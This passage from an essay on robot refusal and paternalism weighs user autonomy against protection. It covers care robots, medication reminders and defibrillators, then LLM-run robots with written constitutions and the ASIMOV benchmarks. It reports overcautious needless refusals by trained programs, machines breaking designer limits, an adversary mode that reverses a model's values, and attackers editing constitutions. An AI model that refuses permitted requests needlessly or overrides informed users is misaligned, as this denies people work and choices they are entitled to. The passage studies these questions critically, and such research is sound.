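| 1 | Supports the user's actions | A grammar checker corrects a serious error after the user has dismissed the suggestion |
| 2 | Acts alone on some subtasks | A guide dog refuses to cross the road |
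| 3 | Acts alone in some conditions | A guide dog pulls its handler away from an obstacle |
| 4 | Acts alone within set limits | A warehouse robot leaves its permitted area to remove explosives from a fire |
| 5 | Acts alone in all conditions | A farm-management system abandons the crop it was designed to grow |

Level 2 corresponds to a refusal and level 3 to a takeover. The higher levels have less to do with protecting a user, since the machine breaks limits set by its designers or rejects its whole purpose. Mirsky recommends that designers keep ultimate control. She also warns that people could exploit a machine's ability to disobey to make it ignore its own safeguards.

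### How people judge a refusal

In *When Robots Say No*, Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025) asked 54 people to rate robots in ten short written scenarios. In one, a supervisor tells a robot to carry a crate loaded beyond the robot's rated capacity. The robot either obeys, refuses and expresses concern that someone could get hurt, or refuses and offers to fetch a dolly instead. Every participant read all ten scenarios, with one of the three responses chosen at random for each.

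Participants rated their trust in the obedient robot at an average of 2.84 on a scale from 1 to 7. They gave 6.11 to the robot that expressed concern and 6.20 to the one that offered an alternative. They considered the alternative the safest response and the expression of concern the most empathic. Most participants were between 18 and 24 and lived in Ukraine, so other groups might answer differently. A more serious limitation is that every request was clearly risky. Nobody rated a robot that refused a safe order, although under the 1% rule most refusals near the threshold would be of safe orders. Every refusal also came with an explanation, so the ratings can't be used to measure how much the explanations helped.

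Kuzmenko and Shvai used the ratings to build the Empathic Ethical Disobedience benchmark, a simulation in which a program receives orders of uncertain risk. The program can obey, refuse in several ways, ask for clarification or propose an alternative. A program that always obeyed caused harm on 70.2% of risky orders. One that refused whenever the estimated risk passed a fixed threshold caused harm on 25.8%. It refused about 11 times per session, and 91% of those refusals were justified. A program trained by trial and error caused harm on 0.5%, but it refused about 19 times per session and only 78% of its refusals were justified, so needless refusals rose from roughly one per session to four.

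Other trained programs caused harm on less than 2% of risky orders in familiar conditions, but on between 8% and 11% when the simulated users were unfamiliar and the risk estimates less reliable, even though the programs refused more often. According to the paper's abstract, blocking the program from choosing unsafe actions "eliminates unsafe compliance", but the restricted program still caused harm on 1.3% of risky orders in familiar conditions and 8.3% in unfamiliar ones. Removing the options to ask for clarification or propose an alternative raised one program's rate of harm from 1.7% to 5.0% in familiar conditions.

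The simulation also calculates how much the user trusts the robot. The trained program that refused 19 times per session scored 0.98 out of 1. But the formula raises trust after any explained refusal, whether or not the order was risky, and doesn't penalize needless refusals. A real user might trust the robot much less after it needlessly refused four orders.

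## When the user knows the risk and accepts it

A guide robot that refuses to step in front of a car its user has not noticed serves the user's aim of crossing the road alive. If the user has noticed the car and still wants to go, the refusal opposes what they want. The English philosopher John Stuart Mill made this distinction in *On Liberty* (1859), using the example of someone about to walk onto a bridge that an official knows is unsafe. Mill argued that if there is no time for a warning, the official may seize the walker and turn them back without really infringing their liberty, because liberty means doing what one desires and the walker does not desire to fall into the river.

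Mill was assuming that the bridge would certainly give way. If it only might, he thought only the walker could judge whether the reason for crossing was worth the risk. The official should then give a warning and let the walker cross, unless the walker is a child, delirious, or too agitated or absorbed to think properly. A robot can rarely be certain that harm will follow, so on Mill's view it should nearly always let a competent adult go on once it has warned them.

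Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, turned a similar idea into a rule for machines. They treat a decision as a plan with conditions. A woman crossing the road to a bus stop has the plan "if I want to reach the stop and no car is coming, I will cross". A bystander sees a car, shouts, gets no response and pulls her back. The bystander's plan is "if a car is coming and she is crossing, I will pull her back". These plans cannot conflict, because hers applies only when no car is coming. Pulling her back from an empty road would conflict with her plan and violate her autonomy.

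Hooker (2018), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, adds that people may use only as much force as they need to stop an unethical plan, such as a mugging.

The woman might instead plan to run across even though she knows a car is coming, and pulling her back would then violate her autonomy. A robot's camera shows the same step off the kerb whether or not she has noticed the car, so the robot has to find out if she knows. A warning helps because someone who had missed the car will stop, while someone who hears the warning and keeps running probably knew about it.

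The American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg developed the distinction in *Harm to Self* (1986). Paternalism means interfering with a person for their own good. Soft paternalism interferes only with uninformed or impaired choices, while hard paternalism also overrides informed, unimpaired ones. Feinberg defended soft paternalism and rejected hard paternalism. He accepted a brief interference to find out whether a choice is voluntary, so an official could stop the walker just long enough to ask whether they know about the bridge. He wanted stronger evidence that a choice was voluntary the more dangerous and irreversible it was.

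This sliding scale is sensible, but a designer could abuse it by setting the standard for deadly risks so high that nobody can meet it. The robot would then stop everyone, and its maker could still call the policy soft.

### Deciding who is able to decide

A robot that respects informed choices needs a test of decision-making capacity. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 provides one for human carers. A person lacks capacity for a particular decision if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain makes them unable to do at least one of four things: understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it, or communicate a choice. Carers must presume that an adult has capacity unless the evidence shows that the person probably lacks it, and they must give the person practical help to decide before reaching that conclusion. They may not conclude that someone lacks capacity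 merely because the decision is unwise.

The rule about unwise decisions blocks a circular argument that would be easy to program. A robot could calculate that climbing a ladder is dangerous for its user, infer that no competent person would do it, and conclude that the user is not competent. Users would then lose the right to accept any serious risk.

Capacity also varies with the decision and the moment. Someone with dementia may be able to decide to go for a walk in the rain but not to repair a gas boiler, and may think more clearly in the morning than at night. A single setting that marks the user as competent or not would therefore often be wrong. A robot could ask the user to describe the danger in their own words, which tests understanding better than a button marked "I accept". But this takes time, so a robot could not do it when someone is already falling.

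Under the Act, a carer may restrain a person who lacks capacity if the carer reasonably believes this is necessary to prevent harm, and the restraint is proportionate to how likely and how serious the harm is. Parliament wrote these conditions for human carers, so it is unclear whose belief would count if a robot restrained someone.

### Refusals that the user may override

Slavkovik and colleagues list the reasons a machine might have for a refusal and say which of them the user may override. The rows on safety and on norms are these:

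| Reason for the refusal | May the user override it? |
|---|---|
| Unsafe for the user | Yes |
| Unsafe for the environment, including other people | No |
| Unsafe for the machine | In an emergency |
| Unethical, antisocial or illegal | Yes |

The top two rows differ in whether the person at risk has consented. An operator can accept a risk to themselves, but the workers nearby have not accepted it and cannot override the machine. In the paper's example of a user who accepts a risk, a surgeon orders a medical robot to take a dangerous approach that it has refused. The example fits badly because the surgeon is the user but the patient bears the risk.

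Elsewhere in the paper, Slavkovik and colleagues contradict the top row. They say the human should have no choice when obeying would seriously harm the user or someone else, and they include the guide robot that sees a driver running a red light among these cases. Mill's distinction would remove the contradiction. The blind user can't have accepted the risk without knowing about the car, so the robot should keep refusing until they know.

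The bottom row is also hard to reconcile with the argument from consent. In one of the paper's examples, an assistant refuses to send phishing emails because it would be immoral. The user may override that refusal, even though the people who would lose their money, like the workers near the machine, have not consented.

Nevejans (2016), in *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics*, a study for the European Parliament, finds it difficult to accept that a robot might restrict a person, even to stop an alcoholic from drinking. In her view, if an order could endanger the user, the robot should give a warning suited to the person's age and understanding, and then obey. It should be able to refuse outright only when third parties could be in danger. Nevejans also thinks that people should be free to refuse a robot's care, even when the care would do them no harm, because forcing it on them would violate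 their dignity.

*ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023* (2023) would let a robot refuse in more cases. In one scenario, a man asks a robot in a care home to fetch a bag that may contain cigarettes. The paper argues that an ethical robot should disobey requests with undesired implications, explain why and suggest an alternative if it can. Under Nevejans's rule, the robot would warn him and then fetch the bag unless the smoke could harm other residents.

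Slavkovik and colleagues want a user who overrides a refusal to show that they have the authority to do so and to agree to assume liability. If only the user is hurt, there is nobody else to compensate, so assuming liability can only mean giving up a claim against the maker or operator. That may be fair if a wheelchair tips over on a slope it had refused to climb, but not if its brakes fail on the way up, because the user accepted the risk of the slope and not of a defect. English law already prevents a business from using a contract term or notice to exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence.

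Shifting liability from the maker to the user with every override would also reward bad design, because the maker could protect itself by having the machine refuse almost everything. Users would then press the override button dozens of times a day, and nobody could tell from their consent whether they had understood a serious warning.

### An old person on a chair

In *Granny and the robots*, Sharkey and Sharkey imagine a care robot that gently restrains an old person from climbing on a chair to reach a cupboard. They fear this could be a "slippery slope towards authoritarian robotics". A robot might go on to take fattening food away from its user, and a house that locked its door whenever the resident tried to leave could amount to imprisonment without trial.

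Sharkey and Sharkey accept that stopping someone from walking into heavy traffic seems advisable, but they question whether anyone can trust a robot to recognise a dangerous activity. Better sensors would help with that. But even if the robot could calculate the exact chance of a fall, that would not settle whether it should restrain a woman who already knows that the chair could tip over.

Jenkins and Draper (2015) conclude that a care robot may limit older people's autonomy in the short term to protect it in the longer term. A woman who breaks her hip may have to move to a nursing home, where other people decide when she gets up and what she eats. A robot that holds her back for a minute to prevent the fall takes away little freedom by comparison. The argument is strongest when the restriction is brief and the loss irreversible. But nearly every injury reduces a person's later freedom,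 so without a limit the argument would also justify keeping her away from stairs and hot water. She might also prefer two more years of running her own kitchen to five years of safety.

Whether a carer should intervene can depend on what the carer knows about the person. *The Rights and Wrongs of Robot Care* (2012) points out that it would be wrong to jump on an elderly person for opening a drawer of sharp knives, but that it might be appropriate if the person had been diagnosed with severe suicidal tendencies.

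Sharkey and Sharkey describe a smart home that relied on this kind of detailed knowledge as a good model. Its designers studied the habits of one man with dementia and consulted his daughter and care workers. The system turned off the cooker or taps if he left them on for some time, but he could override it. If he approached the front door at night, a recording of his daughter's voice encouraged him to go back to bed. If he left anyway, the system alerted the staff. His sleep and continence improved.

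Often the robot can also avoid the conflict. It could fetch the teapot from the cupboard, or hold the chair.

### The medication-reminder robot

Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, and Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, programmed a robot to decide how long to accept a patient's refusal to take medicine. The robot reminds the patient when a prescribed dose is due. If the patient refuses, the robot can accept this and perhaps remind them again later, or it can notify an overseer, such as the doctor. It never forces anyone to take the medicine.

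The robot weighs three duties: to prevent harm, to bring about benefit and to respect the patient's autonomy. Each option gets a whole number for each duty, which is positive if the option fulfils the duty and negative if it violates it. Hooker and Kim give the scores for a medicine that would only make the patient a little more comfortable:

| Option | Preventing harm | Benefit | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
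| Notify the overseer | 0 | +1 | −2 |
| Do not notify | 0 | −1 | +2 |

The Andersons followed the biomedical ethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock in taking "do not notify" as the right answer here. Their program learns a general rule from such judgements. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) explains that the program subtracts the worse option's scores from the better option's, which here gives (0, −2, +4). So respecting autonomy by four more points outweighs losing two points of benefit. The program uses the opposite choice, (0, +2, −4), as an example of a mistake.

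The program begins with a rule that approves every choice. It then raises the minimum difference required for each duty until the rule rejects every wrong choice. If the rule also rejects a correct choice, the program adds another set of minimums that a choice can meet instead.

Suppose the ethicists also consider a case in which missing a medicine does the patient one degree of harm, and decide that the robot should notify. The options do not differ in benefit, and the correct choice is now (+2, 0, −4). One rule that fits both judgements is to prefer the option that prevents more harm or, if they prevent the same amount, the one that respects autonomy more. The robot can apply this rule to medicines the ethicists never discussed.

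The harm from a missed dose usually grows with time, so the robot's scores change too. The robot needs data on how much harm or lost benefit could result, and over how many hours. Suppose the harm rises evenly from zero to two degrees over eight hours, and the robot is set to notify the doctor at one degree. It will accept refusals for four hours and then contact the doctor. If missing a dose causes no harm and only a small loss of comfort, the robot may never contact the doctor. The learned rule determines both how often the robot reminds the patient and when it notifies someone, according to UConn Today, the University of Connecticut's news site.

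Under another rule that the Andersons' program learned, quoted by Hooker and Kim, health workers should challenge a patient's decision if it is not fully autonomous and would cause either any harm or the loss of a great benefit. A robot can use a timetable to calculate harm, but not to tell whether a refusal is fully autonomous. In a simulation described in *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (2024), a resident postpones a reminder once and then acknowledges it, but the robot detects that the medicine is still there. The resident may have forgotten, or may have decided against the medicine and acknowledged the reminder to silence it. One of the robot's options is a follow-up reminder that leaves the resident free to choose. A resident who forgot will probably then take the pill.

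*A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) applied the same general approach to a simulated and a real robot. But a rule learned from few cases can go wrong in new ones. *GenEth* also covers a car that may take control from its driver. The rule learned from four cases approves any option that keeps the car better in its lane or does more to prevent a collision. If a driver leaves the lane to avoid a child, and a takeover would keep the car in the lane and hit the child, the rule approves both taking control and leaving the driver alone. Anderson and Anderson call the rule's results for untested cases provisional.

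Hooker and Kim doubt that ethicists' intuitions are reliable enough to train a machine, although they admit that their evidence about professional ethicists is indirect. They also object to the fixed scores, because the score needed to prevent a violation of autonomy depends on how many people would benefit from it. If violating one person's autonomy would bring one point of benefit to one person, a score of −2 is enough to prevent it, but if ten thousand others would each gain a point, the score must be −10,001. In response to doubts about consensus, the Andersons say that machines should not decide matters on which ethicists genuinely disagree. But a robot beside a patient who refuses a pill can't avoid deciding, since it must either act or keep quiet.

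Hooker and Kim argue that notifying the doctor does not violate this patient's autonomy, because it interferes with nothing the patient plans to do. The patient may prefer that the doctor not know, but their theory doesn't count that preference as a plan. The theory then requires the most beneficial permissible option, which they assume is to notify. Their robot would therefore report a trivial refusal that the Andersons' robot would not. This seems to define autonomy too narrowly, because a patient who knows that every missed pill will be reported may take the pill just to avoid a conversation with the doctor.

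### Reminders that users stop heeding

A robot that can only remind or warn depends on its user to listen. *Considering human/machine interactions*, Menon's guidance from a University of York programme on safe autonomous systems, describes a robot that tells its user the oven is on but leaves the user to turn it off. A user who finds the robot irritating may ignore it or switch it off, and so miss important warnings. Menon cites drivers who wanted to be able to turn off an annoying speed warning even though they agreed it would help them.

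She recommends that the robot track how well it observes the home's social norms, including how often it interrupts. If the result falls below a "disengagement threshold", the robot should drop, delay or soften alerts that are not critical to safety, such as offers of a drink. The user is then more likely to respond to a warning that the oven is on. This approach also suits users who have already made up their minds, because repeating a warning they have understood gives them no new information and mainly pressures them to give in.

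Professional carers seem open to robots, but less so for patients who may not understand them. For *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots*, Londoño, Baumann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 298 people with healthcare experience in the United States, Mexico and Chile. The participants watched videos of robots that deliver supplies, help patients into bed, measure vital signs or help people walk. Their average overall ratings ranged from 5.5 to 6.6 out of 7. Many wanted a human to stay in charge. Participants in all three countries often doubted that robots belonged in psychiatric or children's care, where a robot might frighten patients who did not understand it.

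These doubts are a problem for soft paternalism, which gives a robot the most freedom to intervene when a patient's understanding is in question. None of the videos showed a robot overruling a patient, so the high ratings are not evidence that carers would approve of a robot doing so.

### A life-saving device that patients may switch off

An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator is a small device, usually placed under the skin near the collarbone, that monitors the heart. If it detects a rhythm that could kill the patient, it automatically gives an electric shock within seconds. Under settled medical practice, the patient may have the shocks switched off.

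Rachel Lampert and colleagues set out the guideline in a 2010 consensus statement for the Heart Rhythm Society. A patient with decision-making capacity may refuse any treatment or ask doctors to withdraw it, including treatment that keeps them alive, whether or not they are already dying. Complying is neither assisted suicide nor euthanasia. A clinician who objects on moral grounds need not switch off a patient's heart device but should involve a colleague who will. Staff can reprogram the device from outside the body, without an operation.

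Patients near death have good reason to ask for this, because the shocks hurt and may no longer gain them any worthwhile time. In 2004, Nathan Goldstein and colleagues published interviews with relatives of 100 patients who had died with a defibrillator. Clinicians had discussed switching it off in only 27 cases, mostly in the last few days, and eight patients had received shocks in the minutes before death. Relatives' memories may be unreliable, but a Swedish team led by Annika Kinch Westerdahl examined the records of 125 defibrillators removed after death. The team reported in 2014 that 31% of the patients had received a shock in their last 24 hours. More than half of the patients had a do-not-resuscitate order, and about two-thirds of those still had the shocks switched on a day before death.

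The right to switch off a protective machine therefore does little for users who learn of it too late. The defibrillator precedent supports letting users override machines that protect only them, but it applies less well when they have little time to decide. A patient can discuss the defibrillator with a doctor for weeks, whereas a driver has a second or less to decide whether to cancel automatic braking.

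### Instructions given in advance

Users can avoid deciding in a crisis by giving instructions beforehand. Under the Mental Capacity Act, an adult with capacity may refuse a particular treatment in advance. If the refusal covers life-sustaining treatment, it must be written, signed and witnessed, and must state that it applies even if life is at risk. It applies only when the person lacks capacity, and they can withdraw it at any time while they still have capacity.

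A user may also ask for more protection. A man who drinks too much could tell his robot, while sober, not to bring him a fourth glass of wine. Philosophers call this a Ulysses contract, after the Greek hero who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. If the man demands the wine when drunk, his earlier instruction is good evidence of what he wants. If he cancels the instruction the next morning, when he is sober, the robot should accept the change.

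Hooker and Kim would find no violation of autonomy in either case. They argue that a person who has given informed consent to an interference can rationally make only plans that allow for it. This works as long as the person still agrees, but it treats a sober change of mind as irrational. They also require that the person understand the consequences and have realistic alternatives, so a care home cannot obtain valid consent by refusing a bed to everyone who won't sign.

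The instruction may also come from someone else. Anderson and Anderson (2019), in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*, discuss a patient who asks his robot for a fourth glass of wine after his doctor has told it to contact her if he drinks heavily. Heavy drinking could be a sign of depression, or the alcohol could react dangerously with his medicine. They conclude that the robot should contact the doctor and refuse the wine. If the patient doesn't know about the reaction, telling him might be enough. If he does know and is not depressed, the refusal is hard paternalism, unless he agreed to the doctor's instruction.

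### A worker and a gas-filled room

Suppose a worker stumbles out of a room filling with toxic gas. Her colleague is lying unconscious inside. A robot that controls the door has closed it behind her. She says she knows about the gas and orders the robot to let her back in.

Unless the worker is too agitated to think, Mill would have the robot warn her and open the door, because her death is likely but not certain. Hooker and Kim's rule gives the same answer, because she plans to go in despite the gas, and keeping the door closed would conflict with that plan. Nevejans would have the robot obey after a warning if only the worker is at risk. Slavkovik and colleagues would too, provided that she assumes liability.

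But she may not be the only person at risk, because if she collapses, someone else may go in after her. In 1986 the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health reported that would-be rescuers made up more than 60% of deaths in confined spaces. A robot allowed to veto orders to protect third parties could therefore keep the door shut. However, the colleague is also a third party, and keeping the door shut may kill him. The table of overridable refusals covers only the people an order endangers and omits those who will die if the machine refuses it.

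Suppose the colleague has a 10% chance of surviving if the user waits for the fire brigade and a 50% chance if the user goes in now. If going in gives the user a 30% chance of dying, an average of 1.2 of the two people survive, compared with 1.1 if she waits. If her chance of dying is 50%, the average falls to 1.0. A robot that protected only its user would keep the door shut in both cases.

Feinberg would allow the robot to hold the door shut for a few seconds while it checked that her choice was voluntary, because she has already breathed the gas, and carbon monoxide or a lack of oxygen can impair judgement. The robot could ask her what the gas is and what it will do to her. If she answers sensibly, the Mental Capacity Act's rule on unwise choices would forbid a carer to treat her courage as evidence that she lacks capacity. Jenkins and Draper's argument supports stopping her, since death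 would end her autonomy for good. But the same reasoning would justify stopping every dangerous rescue, including those by firefighters.

Sharkey and Sharkey's doubts about sensors also apply here. If the gas detector is faulty, the robot could close the door needlessly and let the colleague die of a heart attack behind it.

The Andersons' method would need ethicists to judge how to weigh her life, his life and her freedom to choose. If they disagreed, the robot should not decide, but it would still have to leave the door either open or shut. Notifying someone is easier to justify here than with the pills. The robot should call the emergency services immediately, whatever it does with the door.

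Her employer could settle much of this before any gas escapes. The workers could agree, after training and with time to think, that the door will open during a leak only for someone wearing breathing apparatus. This would be valid consent in Hooker and Kim's sense only if workers could refuse to sign without losing their jobs. The employer would also have to keep the apparatus beside the door, because the colleague could die while the worker fetched it from a locked storeroom.

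## Robots run by language models: written rules and tests

The agreement about the gas-filled room can be written as one sentence: "During a leak, the door opens only for someone wearing breathing apparatus." The programmers of the e-pucks and NAO robots would have had to turn that sentence into positions, distances and scores. A robot run by a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text, can use the sentence as written. If it uses a vision-language model, which also accepts images, it can look for a breathing mask in its camera picture without a purpose-built mask detector.

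In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind use the term "robot constitution" for a list of written rules for a robot. The constitution goes at the start of the prompt, the text that the language model receives before it answers. The model then judges whether an instruction violates the constitution.

A danger score like the NAO helper's always gives the same result for the same positions, and an engineer can trace every number in it, but it covers only the hazards the engineer thought of. A written rule, such as one against serving peanuts to people with nut allergies, covers dishes and guests that nobody listed, though its effect depends on how the model interprets it. In a live demonstration, Gemini correctly allowed a user to cut a banana and objected to cutting a hand. Another time, it objected to cutting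 a banana, which it classified as a fragile item.

Gemini also gave a "violation score" of 0% for the permitted banana and 92% for the hand. These scores measure the model's confidence that an instruction breaks a rule. They don't measure danger, since an instruction can clearly break a rule without being likely to injure anyone.

Robots given written rules still need to calculate how to move safely. *Gemini Robotics 1.5*, a technical report, describes a robot that reasons about safety in words and also has low-level systems for avoiding collisions. *ShieldVLA* (2026) describes a way to train vision-language-action models, which turn images and instructions into motor commands, without written rules. A learned component estimates whether the robot can continue safely from its current state. If so, training rewards only progress on the task; otherwise, it teaches the robot to recover. This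 method resembles a safety filter, except that the boundary between safe and unsafe states is learned.

### From a photograph to a rule

Sermanet and colleagues start with an ordinary picture of a home or office. A vision-language model suggests a change that makes the scene more dangerous, such as adding a small child beside the robot, and an image generator draws it. The vision-language model then generates several situations that fit the new picture. For each situation, it writes desirable, neutral and undesirable instructions, and rules that would prevent the undesirable ones. A picture with a chainsaw added to a table led to a rule against pointing a running chainsaw at a living being. The situation matters because a demolition robot may have a good reason to pick up the chainsaw that a robot butler clearing the table lacks.

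The researchers also used 338,265 records of injuries treated in American emergency departments in 2023. One describes a 19-year-old who grabbed a hot flat iron. The model turns such records into scenes told by the injured person or someone nearby, such as a parent, and adds actions that make the injury more or less likely. Injury records can also supply rules, but the rules in the robot constitutions the researchers tested came only from pictures.

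A program combines thousands of rules into a constitution by considering them one at a time. It adds a rule only if the constitution does not already cover it and the rule creates no ethical conflict. One resulting list of 64 rules includes protective duties, such as reminding people about safety and seeking help when a situation becomes unsafe. Rule 17 requires the robot to obtain consent before any action. Read literally, it would stop a robot from pulling a user out of the path of a car. Rule 1 always puts human safety first, so the robot may presumably act anyway. But rule 1 would then also override the refusal of a user who has seen the car and wants to go on.

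### How a ban on harm acquires exceptions

The researchers find such problems automatically by having a language model invent a situation in which a rule fails. The model then amends the rule to cover that situation, and repeats the process until it finds no more failures or reaches a set number of rounds.

In one example, a robot that strictly followed Asimov's First Law might refuse to perform a life-saving operation, because surgery injures the patient. The amended law keeps Asimov's wording and adds an "unless" clause so that the robot can "minimize harm".

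This exception permits the surgery, but it doesn't specify the baseline or how much more weight the robot should give to harm it causes than to harm it allows. In the forcible rescue, either dragging the person to safety or standing by could therefore count as minimising harm. A designer writing a formula has to choose the baseline and λ, but when the rule is a sentence, both depend on how the model interprets it.

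The amendments also make constitutions longer. Ten rounds of amendments lengthened the Three Laws from 370 characters to 1,101. A list of 128 generated rules grew from 12,520 characters to 297,982, or roughly 50,000 words. A list that long would be hard for a person to review and slow for a robot to process before acting.

### Does a constitution improve the model's judgement?

The ASIMOV benchmark, which Sermanet and colleagues released with the constitutions, consists mostly of scenes paired with instructions. Its evaluation part contains 2,273 instructions, and people labelled 1,140 of them. A model's alignment rate is the percentage of instructions on which it agrees with people about whether the instruction is undesirable, and guessing gives a rate of about 50%.

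The researchers tested Gemini 1.5 Pro in two modes. In normal mode, the model judged the instructions. In adversary mode, they told it that its ideas of good and bad were reversed, but that it must still obey its constitution if it had one.

| Constitution | Characters | Normal mode | Adversary mode | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
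| Three Laws after ten amendments | 1,101 | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| Two lines titled "Good Person", amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| 128 generated rules | 12,520 | 85.6% | 63.4% | 74.5% |
| 128 generated rules after ten amendments | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The paper's main result is an average score of 84.3%, compared with 58.6% for no constitution. Most of that gap comes from adversary mode, where a model without a constitution has only its reversed values to follow. In normal mode the gap is 4.1 percentage points, and the two lines about a good person score slightly higher than the 50,000 words. The researchers compared 339 constitutions on the same benchmark, so the best score is probably partly due to luck. Amending the Three Laws lowered their score in both modes.

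A long constitution mainly protects against a corrupted model. In Vanderelst and Winfield's shell game, reversing one sign turned a robot that helped the player into one that sabotaged them. A specific rule, such as staying inside a fence, is harder to reverse because applying it doesn't require a concept of goodness. But this protection fails if an attacker can also edit the constitution.

For this reason, Sermanet and colleagues propose a separate "safety brain" that checks instructions before they reach the robot's body, much like the ethical layer in the NAO experiments. They have not built the whole system, but they tested the check on seven driving situations in which the main model had already produced a dangerous command. The checking model caught all seven when given any one of several constitutions, but it also caught all seven with careful prompting and no constitution.

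An alignment rate of 87.7% means that about one judgement in eight is wrong. A robot at home will probably be wrong less often on most instructions, because the benchmark concentrates on unsafe and borderline ones. However, refusing a safe instruction lowers the rate as much as approving one that causes an accident, so two models with the same rate could differ greatly in the harm they cause.

### Rules from science fiction

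*SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025) applied the same approach to 824 works, mostly science-fiction films, series and novels, and some scientific books about AI. A language model recalled moments in these works when a machine made an important decision, then wrote alternative decisions and rules. In one question, taken from *2001: A Space Odyssey*, a spacecraft's computer has killed one astronaut and must decide whether to let the other back in.

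The full set has 9,056 questions, but people labelled answers to only 51 of them. Gemini agreed with the human labels 79.4% of the time without a constitution and 95.8% with the best one. The fictional machines' decisions agreed with the labels only 21.2% of the time. That contrast is weak evidence about real robots, because fiction writers need machines that cause trouble. The labels also cover only answers that people reached a consensus on, so they leave out the hardest dilemmas. The model worked from memory and sometimes got the plot wrong, including the motive for the nuclear attack in *The Terminator*.

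Some of the generated rules came with exceptions before anyone amended them. One, from the 1920 play that introduced the word "robot", reads: "I shall not initiate violent actions against humans unless in immediate self-defense." Asimov put human safety above the robot's survival, and this rule reverses that order. A care robot following this rule could strike a confused patient who was hitting it with a walking stick. Sermanet and colleagues recognise that rules from these stories tend towards conflict, which is one reason they amend the rules.

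Constitutions based on science fiction did well on the real-world scenes in the ASIMOV benchmark. One with 32 rules and 12,545 characters averaged 82.3%, two points below the longest robot constitution. This suggests that the source of the rules matters less than whether they cover enough situations.

### Noticing a danger nobody mentioned

A robot can pass these tests without discovering a danger itself. In one ASIMOV question, a recycling robot is told to ignore a child beside it and crush the trash, so the instruction already mentions the child. But if a toddler opens a pill case while a robot is tidying the bedroom, the robot has no harmful instruction to refuse. To protect the child, it has to notice the pills, understand the danger and interrupt its work in time.

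*Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (Grover, October 2026) reported that a model may refuse an unsafe request in conversation yet comply when controlling a robot, so good refusals in a test may not carry over to the robot's movements.

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0 as a successor to the first benchmark. The new benchmark comes closer to testing whether a model detects danger. One of its 319 written scenarios describes a three-year-old with one of his grandmother's pills in his mouth. The model has to identify the most likely injury and judge whether an action, such as telling the grandmother immediately, would reduce the risk.

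GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, the strongest models of September 2025, identified the type of injury with an average accuracy of 92.3%. The top accuracy on questions about the effect of an action was only 74%. A protective robot needs both abilities, because a correct diagnosis followed by the wrong action could make things worse.

ASIMOV-2.0 also includes 287 computer-generated videos, of which 94 show a realistic injury. The models recognised risks less accurately in video than in text, with a gap of 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% for GPT-5. They also had to identify the last moment at which a humanoid robot could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro was wrong by 0.75 seconds on average and came within half a second of the human answer in 56% of the videos.

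An error of 0.75 seconds is large if it makes the robot late, because a pan that slides off a stove reaches the floor in less than half a second. The robot also has to start before the last moment to allow for its own delay. Jindal and colleagues found that smaller, faster models, which a robot could run on board, were generally less accurate. GPT-5 mini scored 20% lower than GPT-5 at identifying injuries from text.

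These tests still make the task easier than it would be at home, because the questions prompt the model to look for danger. A household robot would have to watch for danger while doing other work, and nearly everything it saw would be harmless. Suppose it checked one ten-second clip after another for 16 hours a day, a total of 5,760 clips. If it wrongly saw danger in 1% of them, it would make about 58 false interventions a day.

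Another part of ASIMOV-2.0 tests whether models can apply written rules to a picture. For example, a robot may lift up to 10 kg with one arm, must use both arms for objects between 10 and 20 kg, and may not lift anything heavier. The model must point to the objects that the robot may lift. Violation rates ranged from 38.6% to 75%. Models given a clear rule can still break it because they misjudge an object's weight or how it would sit in the gripper. Jindal and colleagues trained a robot model on 200 such examples and brought its violation rate below those of all the major models.

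### Robot models and tests in 2026

Google DeepMind released a newer reasoning model for robots, Gemini Robotics ER 2, on 30 July 2026. IT Brief UK reports that the company called the model its safest for robotics so far on ASIMOV-2.0. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, claim significant gains in following safety instructions and detecting people. They say the model stopped a humanoid robot when a person came near and resumed work once the area was clear. In that test the robot had to notice a person while doing other work, but the hazard was the robot itself, and the developers had specified it in advance.

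Hansen and Xu also tested how precisely the model finds a critical moment in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee. It was off by 0.96 seconds on average. The tasks differ, so this figure is not directly comparable with the 0.75 seconds on ASIMOV-2.0, but an error of about a second would still be too large for catching a falling pan.

The same release introduced another benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic. According to Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, it measures whether a model refuses unsafe tool calls (requests passed between the programs that run the robot), can tell if a task is possible, and asks for human help when uncertain. Hansen and Xu add that it covers monitoring the environment, the part closest to testing whether a model notices a danger no one has mentioned.

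Two other benchmarks test vision-language-action models. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) divides safety into 13 categories and separates problems with instructions, such as accepting a bad order, from problems with perception, such as failing to see an obstacle. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) measures how often a robot completes its task unsafely, which an ordinary success rate would count as a success. Its simulated scenes contain no people, so it can show whether a robot handles objects carelessly but not whether it would protect its user.

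### Homes, hospitals and factories

The results support using these models to give warnings and as an extra check on instructions. The models recognise many everyday dangers that nobody programmed individually, and a mistaken warning usually does little harm. The case for letting them take over is much weaker, because taking over requires good timing and predicting an action's effects, and the models of 2025 were less reliable at both.

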